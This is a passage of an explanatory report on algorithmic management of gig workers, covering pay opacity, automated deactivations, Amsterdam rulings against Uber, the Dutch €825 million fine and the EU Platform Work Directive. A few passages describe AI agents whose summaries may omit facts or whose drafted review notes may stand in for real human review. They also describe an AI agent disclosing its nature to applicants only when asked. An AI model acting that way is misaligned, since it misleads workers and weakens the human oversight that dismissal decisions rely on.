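Drivers also suspect that the software learns the lowest pay each of them will accept. Uber's chief executive gave them some reason for this when he told investors that the company was focused on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Arjun, a courier in Edinburgh, told Human Rights Watch that if he turns down an order for £3, the rider standing next to him may get it for £3.50 or £4. That could be personal pricing, or it could be an auction in which the price rises with each refusal, whoever gets the first offer. If the system exploited willing drivers, those who accepted more trips should have been paid less, but in the Oxford data, drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. This doesn't settle the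 question, because accepting more trips also means less unpaid waiting, and nobody outside the companies can see how they calculate an offer.

In the United States, Human Rights Watch found that six of the seven companies it studied used opaque pay formulas. Shipt, for example, used to pay $5 an order plus 7.5% of the order's value, and now pays according to its software's estimate of the effort. Amazon Flex, where drivers deliver parcels in booked blocks, pays a flat hourly rate of $18 to $25 depending on the place, so a company can manage people by app and still pay them in a way they understand.

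Bonuses make pay even harder to calculate. Mae D. in Portland, Oregon, made 308 DoorDash deliveries in 39 days to earn a $600 sign-on bonus, and accepted some orders at a loss because she could not have reached the target otherwise. After vehicle costs, she earned $14.04 an hour with the bonus, about the local minimum wage, and $8.50 without it.

### Suspensions, and what people do to avoid them

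Platforms suspend or close workers' accounts for reasons ranging from violence and theft to late deliveries, frequent cancellations and low ratings. A failed identity check can also lock a worker out. Most of the US platforms in *The Gig Trap* ask workers to take a selfie, which software compares with the photo on file. A US government laboratory found in 2019 that commercial programs of this kind failed more often to recognise women and people with darker skin. Poor lighting in a car also makes errors more likely for everyone.

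The figure that campaigners quote most on mistaken deactivations comes from a Human Rights Watch survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, conducted between December 2022 and March 2023. Forty of them, nearly a third, said a platform had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those 40 said the platform later cleared them of wrongdoing. A third of the deactivated workers got no explanation, and over a third could not work out how to appeal.

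"Nearly half" means fewer than 20 people, and Human Rights Watch says its sample does not represent Texas, let alone the country. A drivers' association recruited the respondents online and at places where drivers wait for orders, and the researchers could not check the answers against company records. The sample could overstate the share of people cleared, because those banned for good have probably left the trade and were less likely to be recruited. It could also understate that share, because people who were wrongly suspended but never worked out how to appeal would not be counted as cleared.

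The survey is also weak evidence about automation in particular. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, write that an algorithm deactivated these workers, but people locked out of an app can rarely tell whether software or an employee made the decision. Khafagy (2025), in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*, reports on a separate survey of nearly 350 deactivated drivers in New York, most of whom had no warning and no success on appeal. That survey also came from a drivers' organisation. Together, these numbers make it very likely that wrongful suspensions happen regularly, but they don't show how many suspensions are wrongful.

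One shopper's case shows how an error can persist. In November 2020 Shipt told Sandra C., a shopper in Austin, that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she must take an online course. Her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60. She took the course anyway because it seemed easier than appealing. Shipt then deactivated her account for not completing it, and she had to take it twice more before she got her account back six days later. She estimates that she lost hundreds of dollars. Anyone who looked at her record could have corrected both mistakes in minutes.

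Fear of suspension also affects workers whose accounts are open. Just over half of the Texas respondents said they were fearful or very fearful of deactivation. Platforms had suspended Susan, a driver in Nairobi, several times, first for 24 hours, then for three days, then for longer. She told Human Rights Watch that refusing or cancelling trips lowers her rating, so she accepts them. "So you find yourself in places where you don't feel safe," she said. Uber recorded 24,000 assaults and threatened assaults on its US drivers between 2017 and 2020.

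Susan's account comes from Human Rights Watch's 2026 research, based on interviews with dozens of workers with experience in about a dozen countries, including Mexico, the UK, Kenya and the Gulf states. Simet and Bacciarelli, of Human Rights Watch, write that drivers across those countries described accepting unsafe rides for the same reason. The interviews cannot show how many drivers do this or how many come to harm, but they do establish the mechanism, which is the same as in Bologna. Refusing a trip because the pickup is in a dark lane lowers a driver's acceptance rate just as much as refusing one because the fare is low.

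### The platforms' case for automation

The platforms have a reasonable case for much of this. They let strangers into each other's cars and homes, so they need to check that the driver is the person whose licence and record they examined. Selfie checks do this thousands of times a day, which office staff could not. DoorDash scans messages between couriers and customers for fraud. Uber, Lyft and Amazon Flex track speed and braking to check for safe driving, and Uber says it uses trip histories and reported incidents to avoid pairing drivers and passengers who are likely to clash. If a passenger reports an assault at midnight, software can suspend the driver before the next pickup.

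Flexible hours are the benefit companies mention most. Lyft told Human Rights Watch that app work offers "uniquely flexible work opportunities" to people whose other commitments rule out a nine-to-five job. That flexibility depends partly on automation, because a human dispatcher could hardly plan around thousands of people who log on when they like. Uber likewise says thousands of drivers make a positive choice to work with it.

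Fixed rules can also be fairer than a supervisor's discretion. A dispatcher can keep the airport runs for friends, and a shop manager can overlook one person's lateness and punish another's. Luna let most late arrivals pass for months before it recommended a dismissal. A simple count of late arrivals would have flagged the third one, and the employee would have known their standing.

These arguments justify some practices much better than others. Passenger safety can justify suspending a driver immediately, but not leaving the driver without an explanation for weeks. It is also a reason not to push drivers into trips they think are dangerous. Fraud control justifies face checks, but not treating a failed match as proof of fraud. Someone who drives on a few free evenings does have flexibility, but a courier who must make 100 deliveries a month to keep her place in the queue has much less.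 Consistency is a weak defence of a pay system that may offer two riders different amounts for the same order.

The companies could strengthen their case with data, such as how many frauds or assaults their systems stop and how many innocent people they suspend. Human Rights Watch asked all seven US companies for information on pay, ratings and workers' support, and none provided the data. Amazon replied that no Flex driver loses the work through automated technology alone: "There is always a human involved." European courts and regulators have closely examined similar claims by Uber. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €825 million in August 2026 over automated suspensions.

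### What carries over to salaried jobs

Much of the harm in these studies comes from the terms on which platforms hire people, and would be smaller or absent in an ordinary job. Unpaid waiting is the clearest example. A shop pays its assistants even when no customers come in, so it has a reason not to roster too many. A platform that pays by the trip can add drivers at little cost to itself, while the drivers lose income as they wait. Drivers also pay their own vehicle costs. Human Rights Watch calculated median pay of $5.12 an hour for its Texas respondents, a figure that is so low partly because it deducts expenses and benefits that an employer would normally cover.

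Legal status as a worker does not guarantee pay for all working time. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers are workers with a right to the minimum wage and paid holidays. Binns and colleagues point out that Uber still pays drivers only for trips and the drive to the pickup, although the court accepted that waiting for a trip is also working time.

The effect of a low score depends on how secure a person's hours are. An employee on a fixed salary who drops in a ranking might get worse shifts or a smaller bonus, but will still be paid. A shop worker without guaranteed hours is much closer to the Deliveroo rider, because whoever controls the rota can cut her income to almost nothing without dismissing her. Few employees have an acceptance rate that falls when they refuse unsafe work, but a warehouse picker faces a similar choice between working carefully and working quickly when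 a program measures her speed.

Variable pay could also spread from gig work to regular employees. Sellers (2026) raises this possibility in *Your next performance management system might work like Uber*, written for human resources managers. Contracts and minimum wages limit how far an employer could vary basic pay, but employers have more room with bonuses and extra shifts. An employee who cannot see the formula would be no better able than a driver to challenge the result.

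The fault that the Bologna court identified can also occur outside gig work. Any employer can count absences, late arrivals or customer complaints without recording the reasons, and a spreadsheet is enough to do it. Employees usually have a supervisor to talk to and some protection against unfair dismissal, while most couriers have neither. If the employer replaces the supervisor with software, employees keep only the legal protection.

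## When does the law count a dismissal as decided by a human?

In the EU, the main rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. It protects anyone whose personal data a company processes, so a self-employed driver who loses an account can rely on it as much as an employee who loses a job. Companies usually respond that a member of staff looked at the case before the decision was final. Courts and regulators have therefore had to decide, mostly in disputes about Uber, how much that person must do for the decision to count as human.

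### The elements of Article 22

Article 22 applies when a company makes a decision about a particular person without real human involvement, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the article is a prohibition, so it binds the company even if no one objects, although the text is worded as a right not to be subject to such decisions.

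Companies argue most about the word "solely". In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading, which would let an employer escape the rule by paying someone to click a button. Under those guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision (Metikoš 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*).

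A dismissal's effect on the person is easy to establish. Closing a driver's account ends a contract, which is a legal effect, and stops the driver's income. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal added in 2023 that an accusation of fraud could also put a driver's taxi licence at risk.

Smaller decisions are harder to classify. According to the law firm De Clercq, a lower Amsterdam court in 2021 accepted Uber's argument that automatically matching drivers with passengers does not significantly affect drivers. The appeal court took a broader view of pay, reasoning that Uber's pricing system applies to every passenger a driver carries, so the many small decisions together determine the driver's income.

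The 2026 collective action against Uber over pay and ride allocation depends on this broader view. According to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, the claimants' estimates of average lost income apply only to drivers who ended up earning less. These were 48% of the Dutch drivers and 66.7% of the British drivers in the data.

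### Exceptions and safeguards

A company may make a solely automated decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a weak basis at work because someone who must agree in order to keep earning has little choice. Necessity is more promising for a platform, which could argue that it cannot check thousands of suspicious trips by hand. But regulators have interpreted "necessary" strictly, and a method does not qualify merely because it is cheaper than employing reviewers.

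Even a company that can rely on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. None of these safeguards suspends the decision, so a driver can use all of them and still be unable to work for the company until it replies. Stricter conditions apply if the software uses sensitive data such as health records or trade union membership.

### What Uber's staff in Kraków did

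On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber sent each of them a message saying that the decision was final. Three of the messages did not specify what the driver had done, according to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati.

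Uber denied that software had made the decisions. It said a program first checked for fraud against dozens of rules, and then two members of its risk team made the final decision. Under internal protocols, these employees were to look at facts beyond the software's output. The lower court had accepted that people were really involved, but the appeal court overturned that finding, according to Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' side.

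For three of the drivers, the appeal court found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) reports that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the members of its Kraków review team had. Uber also had not explained how the staff influenced the outcome, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or given them a chance to respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to between a temporary block and a final decision.

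The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and the driver did not dispute this. The court therefore found real human involvement plausible enough. The message to the driver had also described the behaviour in question.

This was largely a ruling about proof. Uber failed to show that its Kraków staff had actually reviewed the cases, but the court did not establish that they hadn't. Another company with similar staff could win if it kept better records of what they did. Whether humans were involved was also a separate question from whether the drivers had cheated, since programs and careful reviewers can each be right or wrong about fraud.

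The contrast between the drivers is still useful because an interview lets a driver explain, for example, that a suspicious detour was due to a closed road, even though the interviewer may not listen. A company can also hold interviews cheaply and document them easily.

### When a score is already the decision

Companies can also divide a decision between a supplier that calculates a score and a customer that acts on it. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision.

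The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan. The judges were concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give, and SCHUFA would have no duty to give it.

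The same gap could arise at work if an employer bought a fraud or reliability score from another company and dismissed workers who scored below a threshold. What the ruling adds is less clear when one employer both runs the software and employs the reviewer, because a worker can address both questions to the same company. But the reasoning undermines the defence that software "only recommends". If managers nearly always follow the recommendation, a court has good reason to ask whether the real decision came before their review.

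### The explanation a worker can demand

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. Some scholars argued that a general description of the system, given in advance, was enough. Others replied that people cannot contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it. Metikoš reads the Amsterdam rulings as supporting the second view. The court required information about the factors considered and their relative weight in general terms. According to WageIndicator, the information in the Ola case had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it.

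Uber and Ola objected that such explanations would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The worry about fraud is reasonable, because a driver who knows exactly which pattern triggers an alert can avoid it. The court answered that the companies could give partial information and that withholding everything was disproportionate.

In a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data to reach its result. Showing how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A suspended courier, for example, could be told that the account would have stayed open with two fewer cancelled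 orders.

The Court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. This only happens if someone brings a case, and few couriers will do so over one suspension.

Winning in court does not guarantee an explanation either. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had not given two of the drivers the information that the appeal court had ordered. Six months after their victory, the two were still arguing about why they had lost their accounts. ADCU, the drivers' union that backed the case, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber would owe a further €4,000 for each day of delay.

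The Amsterdam court also limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises the limit, since software can shape a decision that a person formally takes, and points out that Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020. On the Amsterdam reading, genuine human involvement reduces what the worker can demand under the GDPR:

| How the company decided | Position under Article 22 | What the worker can demand under the GDPR |
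|---|---|---|
| Software alone, with no exception | Unlawful | Information about the logic, and compensation for any damage the worker can prove |
| Software alone, relying on a contract or consent | Lawful with safeguards | Information about the logic, human intervention, a chance to state a view and contest the decision |
| Software recommended and a person really decided | Outside Article 22 | A copy of the worker's personal data, but no right to the logic |

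Workers in the last row may have rights under other laws, including dismissal law. The Platform Work Directive separately requires a human to make such decisions about platform workers.

### The €825 million fine

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far was for decisions made without human involvement. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022.

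The case began in France in 2020, when the human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million over information for drivers and €290 million over data transfers to the United States.

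The authority examined two kinds of deactivation. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, for example because they seemed to take detours to raise the fare or accept trips they did not intend to complete. The systems also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

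According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority found that Uber had breached Article 22, and also Article 13 because it had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. The Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says Uber has since stopped the violations.

Uber disputes much of this and has appealed. It said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports a different version, in which Uber *no longer* closes accounts permanently by software alone. Uber also told the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic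 policies that were discontinued years ago" (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026).

Uber's strongest objection is that the fine is disproportionate. It says that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, which would make the fine about €6.5 million per driver. But that count covers only one year of the period at issue and excludes all suspensions for suspected fraud. More than 126 drivers complained, although their complaint also covered other matters and some may not have been deactivated for low ratings. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, notes that the authority has not published the total number of people affected. Without it, outsiders can't judge whether the fine was proportionate.

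Uber's size more easily explains how large the fine was. EU law caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover, which for Uber was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The maximum was therefore roughly €1.78 billion, and the authority imposed less than half of that.

For drivers, the important finding may be that a temporary suspension can breach Article 22. Neither CNIL's account nor the Board's summary discusses whether Uber could have relied on an exception. A platform that automatically suspends a driver after a report of assault would have a better argument that the suspension was necessary, particularly if a person reviewed the case within hours. This fine concerned fraud alerts and ratings, so it does not settle whether that argument would succeed.

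The fine doesn't reinstate or compensate anyone, and the drivers waited about six years for it. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped them obtain their data, is preparing a separate claim for compensation. Sterling notes that such fines are often reduced or overturned on appeal, so even the fine's deterrent effect is uncertain for now.

### A working test for human involvement

Because the Dutch authority found no human involvement, its decision gives little guidance on how much would be enough. The 2018 guidelines and the Kraków ruling are more useful. Together they suggest looking at the reviewer's authority, information and time, and at whether the reviewer used any discretion.

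Authority means the reviewer can reject the recommendation and the rejection takes effect. A reviewer who can only approve a dismissal or refer it to a superior lacks this authority. A reviewer who can reject it, but must justify every rejection to a boss with a target for fast processing, has less authority than the job description implies.

The reviewer also needs the underlying evidence and enough competence to interpret it. BDK Advokati takes the Amsterdam ruling to mean that the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and that the person affected must have a real chance to speak before the decision.

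Neither the guidelines nor the ruling sets a minimum time for the human review. The time spent limits how much the reviewer can have read and thought about, so a court should expect a longer review in a disputed fraud case than in one about an expired driving licence.

The hardest part to prove is that staff used discretion. Uber had written protocols, but they did not help because it couldn't show how its staff had applied them. Records of which recommendations staff rejected, and why, would be better evidence. A high approval rate is ambiguous, because a careful reviewer will approve about 99% of the software's recommendations if it is right 99 times out of 100. Approving every one of several thousand recommendations is much more suspicious.

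### Thirty seconds to approve a dismissal

Suppose an AI agent recommends dismissing a shop assistant for repeated lateness. The manager, who has full authority to refuse, sees a summary of about 100 words and two buttons, and approves after 30 seconds. At an ordinary reading speed, that is enough time to read the summary once, but not to open the attendance records, check whether the rota changed at short notice or ask the employee what happened.

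A court that followed the Amsterdam ruling would probably treat this as a solely automated decision. The manager had the authority to refuse, but she used none of the information that could have led her to do so. The agent also chose what to put in the summary, so if it left out an approved late start, she had no way to notice.

The same 30-second approval could count as a human decision if the manager had worked beside the assistant for a year and discussed the lateness with him twice that week. She would have made up her mind before the recommendation arrived, and the click would only record her decision. Luna's dismissal recommendation in San Francisco is closer to this case, because people at the lab raised the matter themselves and said they had already spoken to the employee. The GDPR probably wouldn't cover a local employee of a San Francisco shop, but under a similar test the lab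 would have a fair case that humans made the decision.

So an employer can't show that a human decided on a dismissal with a log of how long the approval screen was open. It would need notes of the conversations, or evidence that the manager had examined the records. If she approved 40 recommendations in 20 minutes, she may have thought hard about one of them, but the employer will struggle to prove which one it was.

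AI agents could make this evidence less reliable. Uber's fraud software produced alerts, but an agent can draft a plausible review note, with reasons for and against, for the manager to sign. Such notes would look much more convincing than the evidence Uber offered in Amsterdam, even if nobody had thought about the cases. A court might then have to question the manager about what she knew and whether she would have felt able to refuse.

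### Whether the digital omnibus has changed the rule

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the digital omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The new wording would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of situations in which companies may use them. It would also let a company treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

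AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) made a similar criticism. Both organisations campaign for stronger protection. The proposal kept the three exceptions, so it was less drastic than removing the article, but the clause on necessity would matter a great deal for platforms. Uber could argue that automatic suspension was necessary for its contracts with drivers, and the fact that its staff could have checked the cases first would no longer defeat that argument.

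The proposal has not become law in that form. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the change to Article 22. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), negotiators had reached a provisional deal on the package's separate AI law by June 2026, but the part amending the GDPR had fallen behind. Article 22 therefore still applied in its original form. The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows solely automated decisions if the company provides safeguards, but keeps stricter limits for sensitive data.

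## What does the EU Platform Work Directive entitle a worker to?

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR by requiring platforms to explain and review even decisions that software only supported. A platform therefore can't avoid these duties by having a member of staff approve a courier's suspension. But a directive, unlike the GDPR, takes effect through national laws. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to bring those laws into force, and most missed the deadline.

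### Who the Directive covers

The Directive applies to digital labour platforms. These are companies that provide a service at a customer's request, at least partly through an app or website, organise paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and use automated systems to monitor those people or make decisions about them. The company can be based anywhere as long as people do the work in the EU. Ride-hailing, food delivery and online piecework such as tagging images qualify. Short-term rental sites and sites that only list tradespeople for customers to contact don't.

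The Stockholm café where the AI agent Mona manages the baristas would almost certainly fall outside the Directive, because its customers walk in and buy coffee at a counter. Mona directs the baristas at least as closely as a delivery app directs couriers, but the Directive's definition of a digital labour platform also depends on how a company sells its service.

The Directive divides people who work through platforms into those who have, or should have, an employment relationship and those who are genuinely self-employed. The rules on algorithms mostly protect both groups because they are based on the EU's power to protect personal data. The rules on safety and consultation are based on its power over working conditions and protect only employees.

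| Articles | Subject | Do they protect the self-employed? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | Banned data, impact assessment, transparency | Yes |
| 10 | Human oversight, and decisions that only a person may take | Yes |
| 11 | Explanation, written reasons and review | Yes, except "business users" |
| 12 | Safety and health | No |
| 13 and 14 | Consultation or information before a system changes | No |
| 18 to 23 | Redress, private communication, protection against retaliation | Yes |

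The exception for business users could be large. A 2019 EU regulation protects businesses that reach customers through online platforms, and the Directive leaves the review of decisions about those businesses to that regulation. A platform could argue that a self-employed driver who sells rides through its app is such a business. If a court agreed, the driver would lose the rights in Article 11, although a person would still have to decide on any suspension.

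A courier whose contract calls her self-employed can also claim that she is really an employee. If the facts show that the platform directs and controls her work, Article 5 presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a European Commission estimate that platforms wrongly classify one in five of their workers as independent contractors. The presumption covers only the period from 2 December 2026 onward, and it can change the courier's status only if she, her representatives or a public authority brings a case.

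### Data that platforms may not use

Article 7 bans platforms from using automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to collect any data while she is neither working nor offering to work. Platforms also may not use these systems to predict whether she will join a union or take part in collective action, or to infer her health, ethnicity, migration status, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. These bans apply from the start of recruitment. Under the Directive's preamble, platforms also should not rely on workers' consent to process their data.

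Platforms can still check identity by comparing a selfie with an earlier photo of the same person, which the preamble allows where data protection law permits it. Article 7 forbids them to identify someone by searching a database of many people's faces.

On a natural reading, the ban on inferring illness is compatible with the Bologna ruling, which faulted Deliveroo for treating sick riders like any other absentees. If a rider reports that she is ill, the platform could excuse her absence without inferring anything. It could not use software to infer from gaps in her bookings that she has a chronic illness.

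Article 8 treats all such monitoring and decision-making systems as high-risk under data protection law. The platform must therefore assess how these systems affect workers' personal data and ask workers and their representatives for their views. It must give the finished assessment to the representatives, but Article 8 does not entitle individual workers to a copy.

### What workers must be told

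Article 9 contains the right to notice. A platform must tell people which automated systems it uses and what kinds of data and decisions those systems involve. For systems that make or support decisions, it must also disclose the main parameters and their relative importance, including how a worker's own behaviour affects the outcome. It must state the possible grounds for suspending an account or refusing to pay for work.

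Platforms must give workers a concise version of this information in plain language by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. Workers can also request a detailed version. Before the selection process starts, platforms must tell applicants about the systems used in recruitment. Luna, the San Francisco shop's agent, told some applicants they were dealing with an AI only when they asked. An EU platform that did the same would break this rule.

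These duties also cover pay, because the Directive counts the pricing of individual jobs among the decisions that significantly affect workers. Uber would have to tell its EU drivers the main factors that determine their pay and roughly how much each one matters, but it probably wouldn't have to publish the formula. A driver who knew that distance counted most, followed by local demand and the risk of cancellation, could choose trips more sensibly but couldn't check whether an €11 offer was correct.

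Workers may also take their ratings and reviews with them, using free tools that the platform must provide. This could help a courier who has lost her account apply elsewhere, although the Directive does not require other platforms to consider those ratings.

### Oversight, and decisions only a person may take

Under Article 10, which mostly concerns human oversight, the platform must evaluate at least every two years how individual decisions made or supported by its software affect workers, and it must involve workers' representatives. It must have enough staff for this, with the training and authority to override the software, and it may not punish them for doing so. If the evaluation finds that there is a high risk of discrimination or that decisions infringed someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in the future, which may mean changing the system or switching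 it off. Representatives receive the results, and individual workers can ask for them.

Because evaluations can be two years apart, Uber could introduce a new pay system, run it for 20 months and replace it before the next evaluation was due. The platform must oversee its systems throughout, but the only findings it must give workers' representatives are those from the evaluation.

The final paragraph of Article 10 will probably matter more to most workers. It requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any decision that is equally harmful. The preamble defines restricting an account as any limit on a person's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. This could cover a platform that bars a courier from most orders but still lets them log in.

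Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions, even for emergencies. A platform that wants to suspend a driver at midnight after a reported assault needs someone on duty to decide. Large companies can afford a night shift, but small platforms may struggle to.

The article doesn't define what "taken by a human being" involves, so the argument over Uber's staff in Kraków could arise again. The Directive requires the people who oversee the software, and those who explain its decisions to workers, to have competence, training and authority, but it sets no such standard for the person who decides on a suspension. Given the earlier GDPR rulings, a court would probably expect that person to do more than click a button, but it would have to interpret the article as requiring this.

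### Explanation and review

Article 11 lets a worker ask for an explanation of any decision that a system covered by the Directive took or supported. The platform may explain orally or in writing, but must give the worker access to a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons. For more serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must send written reasons without being asked, by the day the decision takes effect.

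According to the preamble, the right also covers "the lack of a decision". That wording could help a driver who suspects the app has stopped offering him good trips since he began refusing bad ones. He has no suspension to appeal against, but he could ask the platform to explain why the good offers stopped. The preamble isn't binding in the way the articles are, though courts use it to interpret them.

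If the explanation doesn't satisfy the worker, she can ask for a review, and in some countries a representative can ask on her behalf. The platform must reply in writing as soon as it reasonably can, and at most two weeks after receiving the request. The reply must be precise and give adequate grounds, so a message that only tells a courier she broke the terms of service should not be enough.

The text of Article 11 does not require the reviewer to be a different person from the one who made the decision. It also doesn't state that a person must carry out the review, although the heading, "Human review", makes that the obvious reading. A platform might therefore satisfy the wording by asking the employee who suspended a courier to review the suspension.

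If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or pay adequate compensation if correction is impossible. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions, including changing the software if appropriate. The preamble gives labour rights, non-discrimination and data protection as examples of such rights.

But a decision can be mistaken without clearly infringing a right. If a platform suspends one courier for another's late deliveries, it has probably breached the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. If a customer falsely reports a missing meal, and the platform records the complaint correctly and believes it in good faith, the courier may struggle to identify a right that the suspension infringed. She can still ask for a review, and a sensible platform would reinstate her once it learned the truth, but it is less clear whether Article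 11 obliges it to.

### A suspension, day by day

Suppose a courier earns €80 a day and works Monday to Saturday, in a country whose law copies the Directive. On Monday 1 February 2027, her platform suspends her for late deliveries that someone else made. She asks for a review the same day.

| Date | What happens | What the Directive requires | Income lost by that morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, Monday 1 February | The platform suspends her before her first delivery | A person must have taken the decision; she must receive written reasons that day and have access to a contact person | €0 |
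| Day 7, Monday 8 February | She is still waiting | A reply without undue delay, but no fixed deadline has passed | €480 |
| Day 14, Monday 15 February | The platform admits the mistake and reopens her account before work | Last day for the written reply and for correcting the decision | €960 |

She has lost 12 working days and €960, almost half her monthly earnings, even though the platform met both two-week deadlines. She could argue that two weeks was an undue delay for a mix-up someone could have resolved in ten minutes. She may well be right, but she would have to argue it after getting her account back, against a company she still depends on for work.

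The Directive does not require a platform to suspend a decision while reviewing it. The courier therefore stays locked out during the review, even if the platform's reasons look weak. EU countries may require suspension, because the Directive sets only minimum standards. It also leaves national dismissal procedures intact, which may help those who count as employees.

The deadlines work even less well for someone who doesn't complain at once. If the courier spends three days gathering screenshots and sends her request on Thursday 4 February, the reply is not due until Thursday 18 February. By then she has lost 15 working days and €1,200. But the two weeks for correcting the decision run from "the adoption of the decision", which most naturally means the original suspension. That deadline would therefore pass on 15 February, three days before the platform had to reply.

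Getting the €960 back is also difficult. Article 11 provides compensation where correction "is not possible", and the platform may argue that it corrected the decision by reopening the courier's account. The courier has the better argument, because reopening the account doesn't restore the 12 days of deliveries she lost. She can also rely on Article 18, which requires countries to provide redress, including adequate compensation, when a platform infringes rights under the Directive. But neither article makes the platform pay automatically, and few people will hire a lawyer to recover €960.

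### Safety, consultation and the right to an expert

The next three articles protect only employees. Article 12 requires a platform to assess the risks its systems pose to employees' physical and mental health, including accidents and stress, and to take preventive measures. The platform may not use those systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers or endangers them. An obvious example would be an acceptance score that pushed drivers into trips they thought unsafe. Self-employed drivers may be under the same pressure but can't rely on this rule.

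Article 13 requires the platform to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce or substantially change a monitoring or decision-making system. The representatives can bring in an expert of their choice if they need help understanding the matter. This right is valuable because specialists had to decipher the data that Uber sent to its British drivers. But the platform has to pay the expert only if it has more than 250 workers in the country concerned and the cost is proportionate.

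There may be disputes over who counts toward those 250. The Directive uses "platform worker" for someone with an employment relationship, so a platform with 3,000 self-employed couriers and 100 employees might claim to be below the threshold. Representatives of a smaller workforce still have the right to an expert but must pay for one themselves, perhaps with money from a union.

If employees have no representatives, Article 14 requires the platform to inform them of the planned change directly, in a document, but the platform does not have to consult them. Representatives of the self-employed, where national law recognises them, can obtain the detailed information about the systems and request reviews under Article 15, but only to protect personal data.

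### Private communication and protection against retaliation

Couriers seldom share a workplace, so they can't easily find out whether others have the same problem. Article 20 therefore requires platforms to give people a way to contact one another and their representatives privately, through the app or by similarly effective means. The platform may not read or monitor those messages. This could be one of the Directive's more useful provisions, because 50 couriers comparing their suspensions can detect a pattern where one courier would see only bad luck. Some couriers may reasonably prefer a messaging group that their platform doesn't run.

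Articles 22 and 23 protect people who complain. A platform may not end someone's contract for using rights under the Directive, and the preamble extends this to suspending an account. A worker who believes this has happened can demand the platform's reasons in writing. If she then shows facts that point to retaliation, the platform generally has to prove that it acted for another reason. This helps the worker because most of the evidence will be on the platform's servers. Article 21 also requires EU countries to let courts order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential.

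Retaliation may still be hard to show when it takes the form of slightly worse offers. A courier who loses her account the day after she complains has a plausible case, but one whose income falls by 8% over the month after her complaint may never know whether the complaint contributed.

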